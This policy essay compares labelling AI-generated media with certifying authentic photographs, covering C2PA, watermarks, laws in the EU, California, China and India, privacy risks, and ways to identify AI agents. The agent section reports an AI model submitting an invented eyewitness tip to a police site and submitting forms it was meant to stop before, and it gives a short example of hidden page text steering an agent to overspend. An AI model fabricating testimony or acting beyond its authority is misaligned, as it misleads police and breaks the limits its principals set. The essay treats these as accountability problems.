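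Companies were quicker to mark pictures, probably because fewer paying customers need to pass off a generated picture as a photograph. Marking can also help a company keep its own output out of the training data for its new models. Google has a further reason to promote marking, since its watermark becomes more useful as other companies adopt it. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) presents Google's partnerships with other AI companies as a way to promote trust across platforms.

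Developers who publish their models' weights gain from wide use, and a watermark encoder is one more component for users to install or leave out. Even a willing developer may struggle to find a watermark it can legally ship with a commercial product. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some published watermark models have no licence at all, and that a project's code and weights can have different licences.

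Platforms want users and advertisers to trust the feed, but labelling means they have to run detectors, deal with photographers who object to wrong labels, and accept that some popular posts may spread less. Meta also runs its own AI generators. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026) justifies signing the code by people's growing need for tools that identify photorealistic AI media. That need already existed in March, when Instagram labelled only 14% of Indicator's test posts, so it was evidently not enough to make Meta label reliably.

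### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires labels but does not require cameras to certify anything. Article 50 gives separate duties to *providers*, who supply AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them professionally. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must mark synthetic sound, pictures, video and text in a form that machines can read. Deployers must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes, and can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone takes legal responsibility for it and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls the publication.

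These duties began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. The delay did not apply to deployers.

The person at home with the generated flood picture has no duty under Article 50. The Commission treats making a deepfake and posting it on social media as a personal activity, which the Act leaves out. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a deployer and has to disclose that they are deepfakes. In both cases, the company behind the generator has to mark the picture.

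Some output needs no machine-readable mark, including source code, very short strings of text and standard edits. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists spellchecking, minor cropping and sharpening for clarity as standard edits, but not removing an object or synthesising a particular person's voice. In the newspaper's flood coverage, the image with the rescue boat erased and the mayor's translated interview would therefore need a mark. The sharpened zoom shot of the car probably would not, even if the AI model had guessed the number plate.

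Article 50 doesn't specify a technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, wrote a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply. Its main commitments for providers are:

- Pictures, video, sound and text inside files such as PDFs get both signed metadata and a hidden watermark.
- Plain text of 200 tokens or more gets only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata. Shorter text needs no mark.
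- The provider offers a free detector, although it may restrict a text detector to verified experts, as OpenAI has done.
- The provider keeps any standard metadata marks it finds on material that users upload for its AI to transform.
- A provider that replaces a detector makes sure the new one still recognises old marks.

IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. By 2 February 2027, the code's signatories also need either a shared way to send a file to the right detector or a public sign in the file that shows which detector to use, so that people don't have to try one company's checker after another.

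The code is weaker on open models and platforms. WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models in its comments on the second draft. The final code has most providers prohibit the removal of metadata marks in their terms of use, but open-source developers only have to advise against it in their documentation. Signatories who run platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata marks, and only on AI-generated or manipulated content, so a platform could follow that advice and still delete the flood photographer's certificate.

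On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories of the Code of Practice, 103 of them for the section on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and may face more requests for information. According to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), enforcement for early signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code.

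Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The EU's AI Office supervises AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can also demand daily payments from a company that ignores its orders. The marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December, so regulators have had hardly any time to enforce it against the most widely used generators.

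### California

*California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that state senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers to coordinate California's rules with the EU's. California's first requirements also took effect on 2 August 2026. As passed in 2024, California's SB 942 required large AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and sound their systems generate, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool.

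Two weeks after the law took effect, the trade publication Compliance Week reported on missing detection tools (Gonzalez, 2026, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*). According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the state then passed SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, which rewrote the duties on detection and provenance. The bill also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now applies to small developers whose generators are publicly accessible in California.

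An amendment from 2025, AB 853, goes beyond labelling. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the text as enacted, which adds duties for three more groups:

| From | On whom | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms | Detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and don't knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host downloadable models | Don't knowingly offer a generator that fails to add the required disclosures |
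| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed a hidden disclosure by default in what new devices capture, and give users a choice about including it |

The platform duty helps both strategies, because it covers data showing that a camera captured a picture as well as data showing that AI made it. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a "large" platform has more than two million monthly users, and file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines count too. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed the manifest. After 1 January, a large platform that knowingly removes it in California will break the law if preserving the data is technically feasible.

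California's duty on hosting sites is stricter on open models than the EU code, because it cuts off distribution instead of relying on advice in the documentation. But a user can still download a generator that adds disclosures and switch them off, or get a model from a site that ignores the law.

The duty on device makers comes closest to mandating certification, but it doesn't explicitly require a signature. The hidden disclosure has to include the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. Ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, can already hold all of this. AB 853 refers to "widely adopted specifications" from a standards body without naming one. If regulators take this to mean C2PA, new phones sold in California will sign their pictures by default, but if they accept unsigned metadata, the law will do little to certify pictures.

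Even under the stricter reading, coverage would grow slowly, because the duty applies only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 on. If people replaced a fifth of their phones and cameras each year, and every new device signed what it captured, coverage would pass the 36% in the earlier example late in the second year. This also assumes that platforms preserve the certificates and owners leave the setting on.

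AB 853 sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for AI companies, platforms and device makers. One violation a day for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large platform could easily afford. The risk would be much greater if a court counted every file stripped of its provenance data as a violation.

### China and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a hidden label in the metadata of synthetic files, and a visible or audible label on content that could confuse or mislead the public. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms check the metadata and show one of three notices. They mark a file as synthetic if it has a hidden label. If it has none, they mark it as possibly synthetic when the user declares it, and as suspected synthetic when they find other traces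 of AI.

The third notice could catch some output from unmarked models, which a system that only reads marks would miss. But it depends on detectors that look for telltale flaws, so it may also cast suspicion on genuine photographs.

The Chinese measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. They let a service supply content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months, so investigators may still be able to find the user. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China had already listed missing labels among its targets in a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI.

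India's amended rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. A service that knowingly lets violations through can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, and for a large network this could be a much bigger threat than a fixed fine.

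| Jurisdiction | Strategy the law mandates | Who has to act | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Labels | AI providers and professional users | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | Labels now; default disclosures on new capture devices from 2028 | AI companies, model hosts, large platforms, device makers | $5,000 per violation |
| China | Labels | AI services, platforms and users | Penalties under existing laws |
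| India | Labels | Services that create or share synthetic media | Loss of protection from liability |

### Why most laws mandate labels

Labels are easier to mandate because AI companies can comply by updating their software. The EU thought four months was long enough to adapt existing systems. A law on capture devices, by contrast, takes effect only as people replace their phones.

Labelling synthetic content also depends more on the law than certifying authentic content does. A news agency may certify its pictures to protect its reputation, but an AI company that expects to lose customers by marking its output has little reason to start alone. It would lose fewer customers if its competitors had to mark theirs too. Fábrega and colleagues therefore argue that policy may be needed to get companies to adopt marking.

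It probably also matters that lawmakers were responding to AI. Generators created the problem, so it seems fair to make the companies that built them pay for the marks. A rule for cameras puts the cost on people who didn't cause the problem, and leaves anyone with good reason not to sign worse off.

These are good reasons to begin with labels, but such laws work best on people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. As companies comply and coverage rises from 5% to 95%, the gain from avoiding a label grows from 71 to 98 points. A company with offices and bank accounts has to weigh that gain against a fine, but an anonymous person with a downloaded model has little to fear from a law that applies only to AI companies and professional users.

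Successful labelling could also slow down certification. If 95% of the synthetic images in a feed have labels but only 5% of the genuine ones have certificates, an image with neither is genuine about 98% of the time. A certificate then raises the probability that an image is genuine by only 2 percentage points, compared with 31 in a feed without labels, and few photographers would buy a signing camera for that gain. The average matters less to the photographer in the flooded town, because an official who wants to dismiss an uncertified picture can still claim that it is one of the 2% that are synthetic.

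## What each strategy reveals about people

If an official dismisses a real picture as fake, a certificate helps the photographer respond, but it may also help the official identify the photographer. Labels are a risk mainly to people who use AI tools. How much either kind of mark reveals depends largely on its design, and people can't always refuse one.

### Tracing a photographer through a signed picture

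Suppose the photographer from the flooded town later sees police officers beating a man they have arrested, takes a picture and publishes it anonymously with its C2PA manifest. If the manifest includes the author's name, the police will know who took the picture. If it includes the time and place, they can check street cameras and phone records to see who was standing there. The certificate may also identify the camera, and its maker or the shop that sold it may know who bought it.

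The police can also link the picture to other pictures. The newspaper published the flood picture under the photographer's name, and if the camera signed both pictures with the same key, their manifests contain the same public key. Anyone who compares the manifests can then see that one camera took both pictures, without breaking any cryptography. Google calls such traceability a significant privacy risk in any provenance system. The risk grows with every signed picture the photographer publishes openly.

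Deleting the whole manifest removes these clues, but it also removes the proof that the picture is genuine.

### What C2PA lets people leave out

C2PA's guiding principles, as WITNESS presented them in 2022, are meant to spare photographers that choice. The specification must not require anyone who makes a statement about a file to identify themselves. It must also let creators, editors and publishers remove sensitive information before sharing the file, as long as later users learn that something is missing.

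The camera signs a list of hashes instead of the statements themselves, so an editor can delete a statement, such as the one about location, and the signature stays valid as long as the statement's hash remains in the signed claim. But the certificate has to stay, because nobody can check the signature without it. If the certificate identifies the camera, the photographer is still traceable even after the name, time and place are deleted. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that some kinds of statement can't be removed either.

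Deleted information can also come back. When a platform strips a manifest, a watermark or fingerprint can lead to a stored copy, and C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* warns that this copy may be an earlier version that still contains the deleted details. Manifests can put the people in a picture at risk too, because they often include a thumbnail. A photographer who blurs a witness's face has to make sure that no thumbnail shows it unblurred.

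People also depend on software makers to give them these choices. According to version 2.0 of C2PA's specification, creators and publishers "always have control" over what provenance data a file includes. Under version 2.2, software makers are only "strongly encouraged" to offer that control.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells a fictional WITNESS scenario about a woman whose distribution partners require her to use C2PA software. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software then attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the switch to stop this is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. This careless default could expose her identity without any attacker. The scenario comes from a report that WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* announced in July 2026. The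 report's seven scenarios explore how provenance systems could expose identities and help others profile or watch people.

### The harms C2PA expected

C2PA has published its own list of ways in which the standard could hurt people. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, explain that WITNESS led this work and held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The list has 38 harms, and C2PA (2024) rates each one. These six bear most directly on the photographer and the viewers:

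| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| People lose anonymity, for instance by including a location by accident | High | High |
| Audiences distrust genuine media that have no manifest | High | High |
| A database reattaches details that someone deleted | Moderate | High |
| Someone tracks the people who look up provenance data | Moderate | High |
| Police search provenance data in bulk, for instance by location | High | Moderate |
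| Governments use manifest databases to track dissidents | High | Low to moderate |

A C2PA task force chose the ratings after consulting experts. These are judgements about what could happen rather than counts of actual cases, and C2PA says they assume an early stage in which only a few companies use the standard. Still, C2PA rates the loss of anonymity as both severe and likely, even though it has every reason to present its standard favourably.

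Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory also pointed out that many of the safeguards are in guidance documents that companies don't have to follow. They thought it was too early to tell whether the safeguards would hold up against commercial pressure.

### Google's one-time keys and Apple's shared signature

Google's Pixel 10 addresses linking by signing every picture with a new key and certificate, so the flood picture and the police picture would not share a key.

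Before issuing each certificate, Google must check that the request comes from a real phone. The phone's hardware confirms that a genuine app on a secure device is making the request, without identifying the user. The usual method, asking users to log in, would create a record of who owns which certificates. Google also promises not to log information, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to a person.

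Google says that neither it nor anyone else can use the credentials to link a person's pictures. Separate keys are strong protection against outsiders, but protection against Google itself depends partly on its promise not to keep logs, which a photographer can't check.

Apple puts the same signature on every reference image. One of its core requirements is that an outside observer can't tell whether two reference images came from the same device. The phone's regular requests for timestamps could still have shown Apple which internet connection the phone was using. To prevent this, Rechsteiner reports, the phone sends them through Oblivious HTTP, which hides its IP address from the timestamp service. Gregory credits Apple with a design in which trust in a picture doesn't depend on the photographer's identity.

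Apple's promise about linking covers finished reference images but not their digital negatives. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* describes a privacy notice in an August test version of iOS 27, which warned that sharing "All Photos Data" might include unique hardware identifiers and uncropped footage. Pictures sent over USB could carry the same information even if Apple had not yet authenticated them. If those settings reached the final version, a photographer who sends the police picture to an editor this way could also send evidence of which phone took it.

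Apple also knows more than outsiders do, because its revocation record links each picture to a sensor. MacRumors reports that when Apple authenticates a picture, it receives sensor data, a hash and the test results, but not the raw photo. This keeps the picture's contents private, but it may not protect the photographer if a court orders Apple to identify the phone that took a published picture.

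Developers cited by InfoQ object that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The servers must process a negative's pixels to turn it into a viewable picture, so encrypting it in transit isn't enough. The photographer has to trust that the servers run the software Apple has published and keep nothing afterwards. Outsiders can examine parts of this system. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the part that runs on Apple's mobile devices, partly to evaluate its privacy. A Pixel avoids the problem because it signs the picture on the phone and doesn't have to upload it.

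| Design | Who could link two pictures by their signatures | What the photographer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA camera with one key | Anyone with both files | The maker and the shop not to name the buyer |
| Pixel 10 | Possibly Google, if it broke its promise | Google's no-logging policy |
| Apple Reference Image | Apple, through its revocation record | Apple's servers and the secrecy of that record |

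However, Apple's record lets the company revoke fakes signed with a stolen sensor key. If Google keeps nothing that connects a phone's certificates, photographers will have more privacy from the company, but it will struggle to revoke fakes from a compromised Pixel.

Neither design can keep a photographer anonymous in a small crowd. If 40 people saw the beating and only three owned an iPhone that can take reference images, the signature cuts the list of suspects from 40 to three. Forensic examiners can also compare the faint noise pattern that each sensor leaves in its pictures, which an anonymous signature doesn't by itself remove.

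### What an AI label can contain

A watermark can record only that AI made an item, or it can also carry a number linked to an account or a single session. If someone generates a cartoon mocking the president in a country that jails people for it, the police can learn from a watermark without a number only that AI drew the cartoon. If the watermark carries a number, anyone who can read it and match it to an account may also learn who asked for the cartoon.

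Anthropic and OpenAI leave user information out of their text watermarks. The 136-bit payload that Google's SynthID-O hides in pictures has plenty of room for it, since 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. That doesn't mean Google puts account numbers there, but users can't read the payload, so they have to take the company's word for what it contains.

A number that means nothing to outsiders can still identify a user to the company if the company records which account produced each number. The same is true of the metadata identifiers that India's rules call for.

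Even a watermark that encodes only "AI" can help the police if only one company's detector recognises it, because they then know which company to ask for records. Those records may include the prompt and the account, which the company can keep whether or not it watermarks its output.

A label also reveals that someone used AI. A job applicant who writes a letter in Portuguese and has Claude translate it may not want the employer to know. The applicant can avoid the watermark by choosing another tool, but a provider that follows EU law has to mark its output whatever the customer prefers. Labelling therefore gives people less choice about what they reveal than certification does, since photographers can usually leave signing switched off.

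### Sending private material to a detector

Checking a mark can also expose the person who checks it. But software needs only public information to verify a signature, so it can run the check on the viewer's own device, as Apple's devices do with reference images.

Many watermark detectors depend on a secret that a company keeps on its own servers, so people have to upload a file to check it. Suppose a woman receives a sexual image of herself that she believes is a deepfake. To check it for a watermark, she has to send it to a company, and Google's public detector also requires her to sign in. If the first detector finds nothing, she may have to send the image to several more companies. A journalist with a leaked recording has the same problem, and uploading it could endanger the source.

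A public watermark key, as in Meta's design for text, would reduce this risk because people could run the weaker test on their own computers, though forgers could use it too.

Checking a certificate is not always private either. If a manifest is stored online, the server that supplies it can record who asked for it, and C2PA's list of harms includes this tracking of viewers. The list also includes the possible use of fingerprint databases by governments or companies to scan private messages. That danger applies to both strategies, since a fingerprint can identify a photograph as easily as a generated picture.

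### Which strategy costs more privacy

The simplest form of certification reveals more about people than the simplest form of labelling. A camera that signs everything with one key lets anyone link its owner's pictures to one another, while a watermark with no payload reveals only that someone used AI. The consequences can also be much worse for a photographer whom the police identify than for a job applicant whose translated letter reveals that they used AI.

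Design can reverse which strategy reveals more about people. A Pixel's signature reveals less about the phone's owner than a watermark containing an account number reveals about the account holder. The woman with the deepfake also has to disclose more to check a label than a viewer does to check a signed photograph.

Even a well-designed certificate reveals something about a person. A label identifying an image as machine-made can be true without referring to anyone, but a certified photograph of the beating is evidence that someone with a camera was nearby at the time, even if the signature reveals nothing else. An unsigned photograph suggests this too, but its photographer, if questioned, could claim that AI made it. If the photograph is certified, neither the photographer nor the police can use that excuse.

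The photographer can still refuse to sign, but an unsigned picture becomes less credible as certification spreads. In the feed where 95% of genuine pictures have certificates, an unsigned one has only a 10% chance of being genuine. People with the best reasons to stay anonymous would then have to choose between identifying themselves and being doubted.

A news organisation can ease that choice by vouching for the picture under its own name, but the police may order it to identify the photographer. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers a photographer who wants to show an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters without giving a name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, so that no government can force it to. Cryptographers have developed signatures that prove membership of a group without revealing which member signed. But if one of the agency's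 photographers used such a signature to certify a fake, the agency couldn't tell from the signature who was responsible.

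## What has to be identified when an AI agent acts

The police may also need to know who is behind something sent to them. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip about a real unsolved killing through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the public can send information to the Philadelphia police. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the case page, but it had invented the sighting.

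Anthropic was running a test in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains. Under the rules listed in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but no rule prohibited submitting a form. The case page did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), so there was nothing for the supposed sighting to match.

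A spam filter caught the tip, and nobody at the department read it. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the department as calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That is true of the outcome, but Anthropic did not run the spam filter that kept the tip from detectives.

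If the tip had reached a detective, the detective would have needed to know whether it came from a witness before spending a day on it. A note saying only "sent by an AI agent" would not have settled that, because a witness with a disability might use an agent to fill in the form. A suspicious detective would then have needed to call someone who could explain the tip and stop the agent from sending more, but the name and contact fields were blank. An investigator would later have wanted the agent's instructions and a list of the other sites it had visited, which were in Anthropic's logs.

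### Six meanings of an agent's identity

These needs require different facts, but people call all of them "the agent's identity". The *operator* is whoever runs the agent, and the *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for.

| What one might identify | In the Philadelphia case | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Finding a fault that other agents built on the same model share |
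| The software around the model | Anthropic's automated test program | Finding bad instructions or missing safeguards |
| The running instance | The run that sent the tip | Stopping it and tracing what else it did |
| The operator | Anthropic | Having someone to call |
| The principal | Anthropic again | Learning who wanted the task done |
| The authority granted | Tasks on webpages, with a short list of exceptions | Judging whether the agent went beyond its permission |

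Anthropic made the model, wrote and ran the test, and was its own customer, which makes investigation easier. Outside a test, one company usually supplies the model, another builds the agent, and someone else gives it a task.

The model's name is easy to report but does little to identify which agent acted. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. An instance is more specific but may last only minutes. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns against permanently tying an agent's identity to an internet address, a device or a model instance, since all of these can change while the agent keeps working. A sensible log would probably record a lasting name for the agent and a separate number for each run.

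Responsibility for an agent is also separate from the agent's permission to act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes *ownership*, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from *delegation*, a temporary right to act that the owner can revoke early. In Philadelphia, ownership was clear once Anthropic came forward, and the problem was that the delegation left room for a false witness statement.

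### A booking agent and its subagent

Suppose the flood drives a resident out of their home, and they ask an agent to book a hotel room for three nights, for no more than $400 in total. The agent passes part of the job to a *subagent*, a second agent that another company runs, and the subagent deals with the hotel.

If the subagent pays $900 for a suite, people will want to know what it was authorized to do, which depends on whether the resident's limit reached it. If it did, the subagent exceeded its permission. If the first agent dropped the limit when it handed over the job, that agent's operator should explain why. Knowing the name of the model would hardly help establish what the subagent was authorized to do.

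If the subagent gets stuck in a loop and reserves every room in the building, the hotel needs to recognise and block that running instance, then reach the operator, but it doesn't need the resident's name. If customers all over the country get bookings for the wrong month, the cause is probably a model or program that misreads dates, and the hotel should complain to its developer. If someone used a stolen card, the police will need to identify the principal, who may be unknown to the developers of both agents.

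*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes what a delegation should contain: the human principal, the task, the permitted tools and kinds of action, the destinations to which the agent may send data, a budget and an expiry time. Whatever an agent passes on must be a subset of what it holds. If *A*₁ is the first agent's authority and *A*₂ the subagent's, then

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁

The resident's agent might be allowed to search, reserve and spend up to $400 until midnight. It could let the subagent search and reserve until six o'clock, but not spend money. Hidden text on a hotel page instructing visiting agents to buy the suite could still confuse the subagent, but the subagent would be unable to pay.

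Someone still has to check the rule at every handover. As of April 2026, *AI Identity* found no deployed standard for verifying a delegation that passes through several agents, and called this the central gap in accountability.

Tracing responsibility can also fail inside a single company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which investigators know which agent was at fault but can't connect it to an accountable principal. Several people may share the agent's account, the agent may serve many people without recording whose task it was doing, or the company's identity system may never have linked the agent to anyone. A booking company could therefore have a perfect log of the agent that bought the suite and still not know which customer had sent it.

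The hotel does not need all of this. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can confirm that an agent is authorised to do something without learning who authorised it. Flanagan worries that services will collect more than this and link one person's agents across sites. A traveller's browsing history might show only visits to airline websites, but an agent's instructions can reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller is hiding from an employer.

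### Chan and colleagues' agent IDs

Much of this discussion goes back to proposals that Alan Chan and colleagues made before agents were common. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It examines three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

The three would have worked differently in the Philadelphia case. With an identifier on the form, the police would have known whom to call that night, provided somebody opened the message. A monitor that read each form before submission might have blocked a made-up eyewitness account. The log exposed the tip, but only when Anthropic got round to reading it.

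In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out the identifier in more detail. They would give an ID to an instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and make information about it available to anyone deciding whether to deal with it. That information might include safety certifications or a contact who can shut the system down. They compare these IDs to aircraft identifiers, which let a crash investigator look up the aircraft's history and learn about others of the same type. They thought IDs were most warranted for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for instance by moving money or contacting people.

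An operator with bad intentions would rather have no ID, so Chan and colleagues looked for parties who could demand one, including the services that agents use and the companies that rent out computing power. A hotel, for example, can turn away an agent without an ID, at least if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. AI labels on pictures mostly lack this source of pressure. Chan and colleagues also acknowledged that making agents visible can expose their users and concentrate power in whoever holds the information.

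A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), included identifiers in a larger set of tools. Some would bind an agent to a person or company responsible for it, and others would let people report incidents or undo an agent's actions. An ID alone would have given the Philadelphia police a phone number, but it would not have removed the false tip from their records.

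*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts a similar principle, which it calls "traceable identity". Under it, model developers report changes to the model, such as further training, so that others can check the agent again. Agent developers build the system that issues credentials, and deployers manage them. The credentials must be limited in scope and time, and the agent must not be able to give them to another agent. The ban on transfers is a little awkward for agents that use subagents, and presumably means that each subagent needs its own credential.

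The choice to identify the instance is more contested. *How to Count AIs* (2026) avoids the question of whether "the same" agent persists over time by proposing a legal entity, the A-corp, whose actions all carry a cryptographic signature. If an A-corp breaks into a network, investigators trace the signature back through the chain of delegation to a master key, and from there to the A-corp and its human principal. This signature seems better than an instance ID for deciding who pays, because a chat session can't be sued. It is less useful to a hotel that wants to stop one runaway subagent without blocking every customer of the same company, and a stolen key would point to the wrong party, as it would with a camera.

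### Carrying the two strategies over to conduct

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, treat an agent's actions as an extension of AI-generated content, because the output of the same kind of model can now be a command as easily as a paragraph. On that view the two strategies have natural counterparts:

| Strategy | For content | For conduct |
|---|---|---|
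| Labelling the synthetic | The generator marks a picture | The agent or its operator marks a request |
| Certifying the authentic | The camera signs a photograph | A visitor proves that a human is present |

A marked request might carry the operator's digital signature. A human visitor might show a *personhood credential*, a proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal who they are.

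The arithmetic of missing marks in the 1,000-image feed applies unchanged to agents, as does its main caution. Even if some agents mark their tips to a police site, the unmarked tips will include nearly all those from operators who wanted their agents to pass as people.

Other parts of the analogy fail. A click has no equivalent of the millions of pixels that can hide a watermark in a picture. The Philadelphia tip contained text, but its roughly 30 words were too few for a reliable text watermark. So the mark usually has to accompany the action as separate data, like a picture's metadata, and an operator can omit it just as easily.

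Timing is a bigger difference. A newsroom can spend a week checking a flood picture and withdraw it if it turns out to be false, but a service has to decide about a payment or a form before the action takes effect, often in well under a second. Novaknown reports a related test in which Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. Even a perfect record of who submitted the forms would not have reversed the submissions.

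Some actions are less hurried, though. The police had safeguards that gave them time to discard the tip, and a hotel can accept a booking provisionally. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends deliberately building in such time. Before anything unusual or irreversible, the service would apply a spending cap or ask the person for a fresh confirmation. Afterwards, it would issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. These controls work even when an agent provides no evidence of what it is.

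The third failure concerns what counts as authentic. A photograph is supposed to come from a camera, so a generated picture isn't an authentic photograph, but a booking made by an AI agent can be an authentic booking. One travel manager may properly run 200 agents, and proof that the manager is a real person would not show which of the agents' bookings the manager had approved. A signed-in account doesn't show this either. Loosemore treats a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

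A person with valid proof of personhood can still send the police a false tip. Most services need to know whether someone entitled to authorise a particular action did so, which a label of "AI" or "human" does not show. A police tip line is at least partly an exception because it is meant to collect testimony, which only a person can give, even if an agent types it.

### Watermarks in behaviour

Some researchers have tried to put the hidden signal in the agent's actions. A single click carries too little information to hold it, but an agent that acts for a whole day makes many choices, and a secret key can bias those choices.

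*Agent Guide* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates an agent's decision about what to do from how it carries that decision out. On a social network, the decision might be to bookmark a post, and carrying it out would include choosing the tags. The method uses the key to make some decisions slightly more likely, as the green list does with words, and leaves the execution natural. A later test checks whether the favoured decisions appear too often. In simulated social media activity, the method detected marked agents with few false positives.

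A watermark that favours some actions changes what the agent does, which matters more than an odd synonym in a text. *AgentMark* (2026), by Huang and colleagues, addresses this as the distortion-free text schemes do. The agent lists its possible next actions with a probability for each, and the key guides the random choice among them. The marks can carry an identifier of several bits. In tests with simulated physical tasks, software tools and social media, Huang and colleagues recovered the identifier even from incomplete logs, and the agents performed about as well as they did without the marks.

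To roughly estimate who could use such a watermark, suppose every choice is between two equally likely actions and the key favours one of them.

- If the agent always takes the favoured action, an unmarked visitor has a 1 in 128 chance of matching the key on seven choices in a row. So at least seven choices are necessary to keep false positives below 1%.
- If the agent takes it only 65% of the time, the score from the green-list formula is 0.3√*k* after *k* choices. It reaches the 1% threshold of 2.33 after about 60.
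- An identifier that distinguishes a million agents needs 20 bits. Each of these choices can carry at most one bit, so the detector has to see at least 20 of them, and more if some are missing.

A social network that watches an account for a month sees enough choices for a detector to work. The hotel sees only one booking, and the subagent would have paid for the suite before the detector had the 60 choices it needs. Many of the choices are also forced. Once an agent has decided to send a form, it has to press "Submit", so that step, like a closing bracket in a computer program, carries little signal.

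Like every watermark, the method also needs the operator's cooperation. It may be most useful to the operator itself, for example to show that a log of actions came from its agent. A stranger who receives a single request learns far more from an open statement of who sent it.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Lawmakers have so far relied on open disclosure. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

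If the resident's agent phones the hotel and talks to the receptionist in a natural voice, this duty clearly applies. If it fills in the hotel's web form, the case is less clear, because the agent interacts with a website and the receptionist sees only a reservation. The Philadelphia tip is ambiguous in the same way, and Philadelphia is also outside the EU. Even where the duty applies, the receptionist learns that the caller is an AI but nothing about its operator, principal or budget.

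California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. As passed, the law covers only sites and apps with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States.

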